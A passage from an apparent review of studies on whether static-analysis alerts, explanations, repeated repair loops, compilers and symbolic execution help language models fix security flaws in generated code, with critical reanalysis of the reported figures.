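These counts are weaker evidence than they appear to be, because the results for DeepSeek and Qwen2.5-72B combine three runs of the same tasks. Only 11 of Semgrep's 225 rules interrupted the models, and only six did so often enough to be informative. Still, the pattern fits the repair results in Rashidi's study, where models did well when they could replace an unsafe call with a standard safe one.

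### Does it help to explain the alert?

A raw alert locates the problem but may include little about how to fix it. In the earlier archive example, the model failed to stop the attack when given only CodeQL's raw alert. When Yan and colleagues also gave it an explanation of the attack and steps to prevent it, the model added the missing check that every file would end up inside `/tmp`.

The study compared three versions of CodeQL's report across eight models: the raw alert, the alert with an explanation by GPT-4o, and the alert with an explanation by the model doing the repair. The table gives the average change, in percentage points, in the share of programs with the target weakness.

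| Feedback | SecCodePLT | SecurityEval | CyberSecEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw alert | −1.7 | −4.7 | −5.5 |
| GPT-4o's explanation | −2.9 | −5.8 | −4.2 |
| The model's own explanation | −1.6 | −2.0 | −4.9 |

Yan and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's explanations help on SecCodePLT and SecurityEval but not on CyberSecEval. However, the results on the first two benchmarks contain impossible figures. The earlier problem with SecCodePLT also affects the explained alerts. On SecurityEval, 25.6% of the programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite repaired with GPT-4o's explanations reportedly have the target weakness, but only 20.7% have any weakness. Raw alerts did best on CyberSecEval, the only one of the three benchmarks without such contradictions.

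They suggest that explanations work less well on CyberSecEval because its programs contain more types of flaw at once, which makes the explanations longer, and weaker models may carry out only some of the steps. StarCoder2-15B's results fit this account, since the target weakness remained in 18.7% of its programs after GPT-4o's explanations but only 11.8% after raw alerts. GPT-3.5 did better with the explanations, at 10.6% compared with 13.7% after raw alerts.

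The rows for GPT-4o give a rough idea of how much of the difference between conditions could be chance. When GPT-4o does the repair, "GPT-4o's explanation" and "the model's own explanation" are practically the same procedure, yet on CyberSecEval they produced programs with at least one flaw 19.3% and 23.4% of the time. That 4-point gap is larger than most of the differences between the averages in the table.

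GPT-4o's two results on the other benchmarks were close. Because GPT-4o was itself the teacher, the close match can't show whether a strong model needs an outside teacher, though Yan and colleagues read it as a sign that such a model no longer does.

In this experiment, a model's own explanation of the scanner's alerts comes closest to combining the scanner's report with a second look. On average, it was no better than the raw alert on any benchmark, and for weak models it could be harmful. When Llama 3.1 8B repaired its SecurityEval programs after explaining CodeQL's alerts to itself, the share with at least one flaw rose from 40.5% to 51.4%. The clearest exception was GPT-3.5, which had fewer target weaknesses on all three benchmarks when it explained the alerts itself.

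How specific the advice is may matter more than whether it comes from a scanner or the model itself. In the self-criticism experiment by Firouzi and Ghafari, 64% of GPT-4o's programs were secure when its critique named particular lines, functions or changes, compared with 56% when it gave general advice such as "sanitize inputs". Specificity may not have caused the difference, though, because the model may have written more detailed critiques for tasks it could already handle well.

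The comparison by Lunghi and colleagues also hints at this. Steering's recommended fixes came from GPT-5.2 rather than Semgrep. The newer model had written one for each rule before the experiment. A related method, Comment, inserted only Semgrep's own message into the code. On RiskyPy, DeepSeek gained 11.9 points with Steering but lost 6.8 with Comment, though that loss was not statistically significant.

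The recommendations also seem to make models more likely to act on alerts. On BaxBench, Semgrep flagged 35.3% of DeepSeek's applications after Comment, about the same as without feedback. It flagged 3.6% after Steering, but many of the applications had stopped working. Comment and Steering also differ in other ways, such as how much code the system deletes after an alert, so the recommendations may not explain the whole gap. Still, some of the scanner's apparent benefit may come from a stronger model's advice.

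### Repeating the repair until the alerts stop

Scanner feedback looks more effective in studies where repair ends once the scanner raises no more alerts. Gong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write programs for the 67 SecurityEval tasks whose weaknesses CodeQL can detect, then scanned every program with CodeQL and Bandit. If either scanner raised an alert, the model received the program back with the weakness's ID number and definition, and tried to fix it. The model had up to five repair attempts.

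On average, the scanners flagged about 45 programs at the start and 10 at the end. GPT-3.5 repaired 65.9% of its own flagged programs and GPT-4 repaired 85.5%. In the earlier single-attempt test, they repaired 30.4% and 54.9% of their own vulnerable programs.

Gong and colleagues take this as evidence that feedback-driven repair is promising. But giving the model more attempts could by itself produce a rise of this size. If each attempt had an independent 54.9% chance of success, GPT-4's chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts would be

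1 − (1 − 0.549)⁵ ≈ 98%

The same calculation gives 84% for GPT-3.5. Both figures are above what the models achieved. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that misunderstands a flaw is likely to misunderstand it again. That may be why progress slowed after the second round.

The two sets of rates aren't strictly comparable either, partly because human reviewers checked every repair in the single-attempt test. In the loop, a program went through another round of repair only if the scanners still flagged it. Gong and colleagues reviewed the final programs by hand, but they don't report how many that had passed the scanners were still vulnerable.

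The scanner was still useful in this loop because it determined which programs were sent back and when to stop. Gong and colleagues had originally planned to have the model do this, but they dropped the idea after seeing how poorly GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 detected vulnerabilities. There is therefore no self-review version to compare with.

GPT-4's detection results give a rough idea of how such a version might have gone. It flagged about 70% of the vulnerable programs in that test, so if it had reviewed each program once and repaired only those it flagged, it could have fixed at most that share. Scanners have an advantage in the loop because the experiment counts only the flaws they detected. The 85.5% figure excludes flaws that CodeQL and Bandit both missed.

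### Compilers and symbolic execution

Compilers and symbolic execution can also give the model outside information. A compiler reports code it can't translate. This rarely exposes a vulnerability directly, but it does show the model that a repair has damaged the program. Symbolic execution can be much more specific. It runs a program with symbols in place of actual inputs, works out which inputs lead down each path, and can produce one that makes a check fail. For the image program on a 32-bit machine, it could in principle give the model the number 419,431 rather than a general warning about unchecked multiplication.

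In *Improving LLM-Assisted Secure Code Generation through Retrieval-Augmented-Generation and Multi-Tool Feedback*, Sriram, Pandita and colleagues (2026) had two small models write short C and C++ programs like those in programming contests. The GCC compiler, the static analyzer CodeQL and the symbolic execution tool KLEE then checked each program, and the model had up to three attempts to satisfy all of them. The prompt also included examples of similar repairs that had worked earlier.

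| Programs with this problem | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B, before | After | CodeLlama-7B, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't compile | 39.8% | 20.4% | 49.7% | 28.7% |
| Serious CodeQL alert | 36.4% | 1.5% | 58.6% | 22.2% |
| Compiles but fails KLEE's checks | 60.1% | 5.7% | 20.0% | 12.2% |

The share of DeepSeek's programs counted as insecure fell from 36.4% to 1.5%, a surprisingly large drop for such a small model, but the final figure may be too low because a fifth of its final programs didn't compile. Sriram and colleagues count a program as insecure if CodeQL reports a serious problem in it, so a program that CodeQL couldn't analyse would presumably count as secure.

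DeepSeek's starting figures are also odd. If both percentages refer to all of its programs, 39.8% didn't compile and 60.1% compiled but failed KLEE's checks, leaving almost none that passed both. Either the model was nearly useless at these tasks, or the two rates were calculated from different totals.

Sriram and colleagues describe CodeLlama as the more "stubborn" model, contrasting its "over 36%" reduction in vulnerabilities with DeepSeek's 96%. But CodeLlama's figure is in percentage points, while DeepSeek's is a relative reduction. CodeLlama's relative reduction was 62%. In percentage points, the two models improved by almost the same amount, 36.4 for CodeLlama and 34.9 for DeepSeek.

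As in the other loops, the same tools supplied the feedback and graded the result. The experiment did not test self-review alone or remove one tool at a time, so its results cannot show how much KLEE, CodeQL's alerts, the earlier repairs in the prompt, and the extra attempts each contributed to the improvement.
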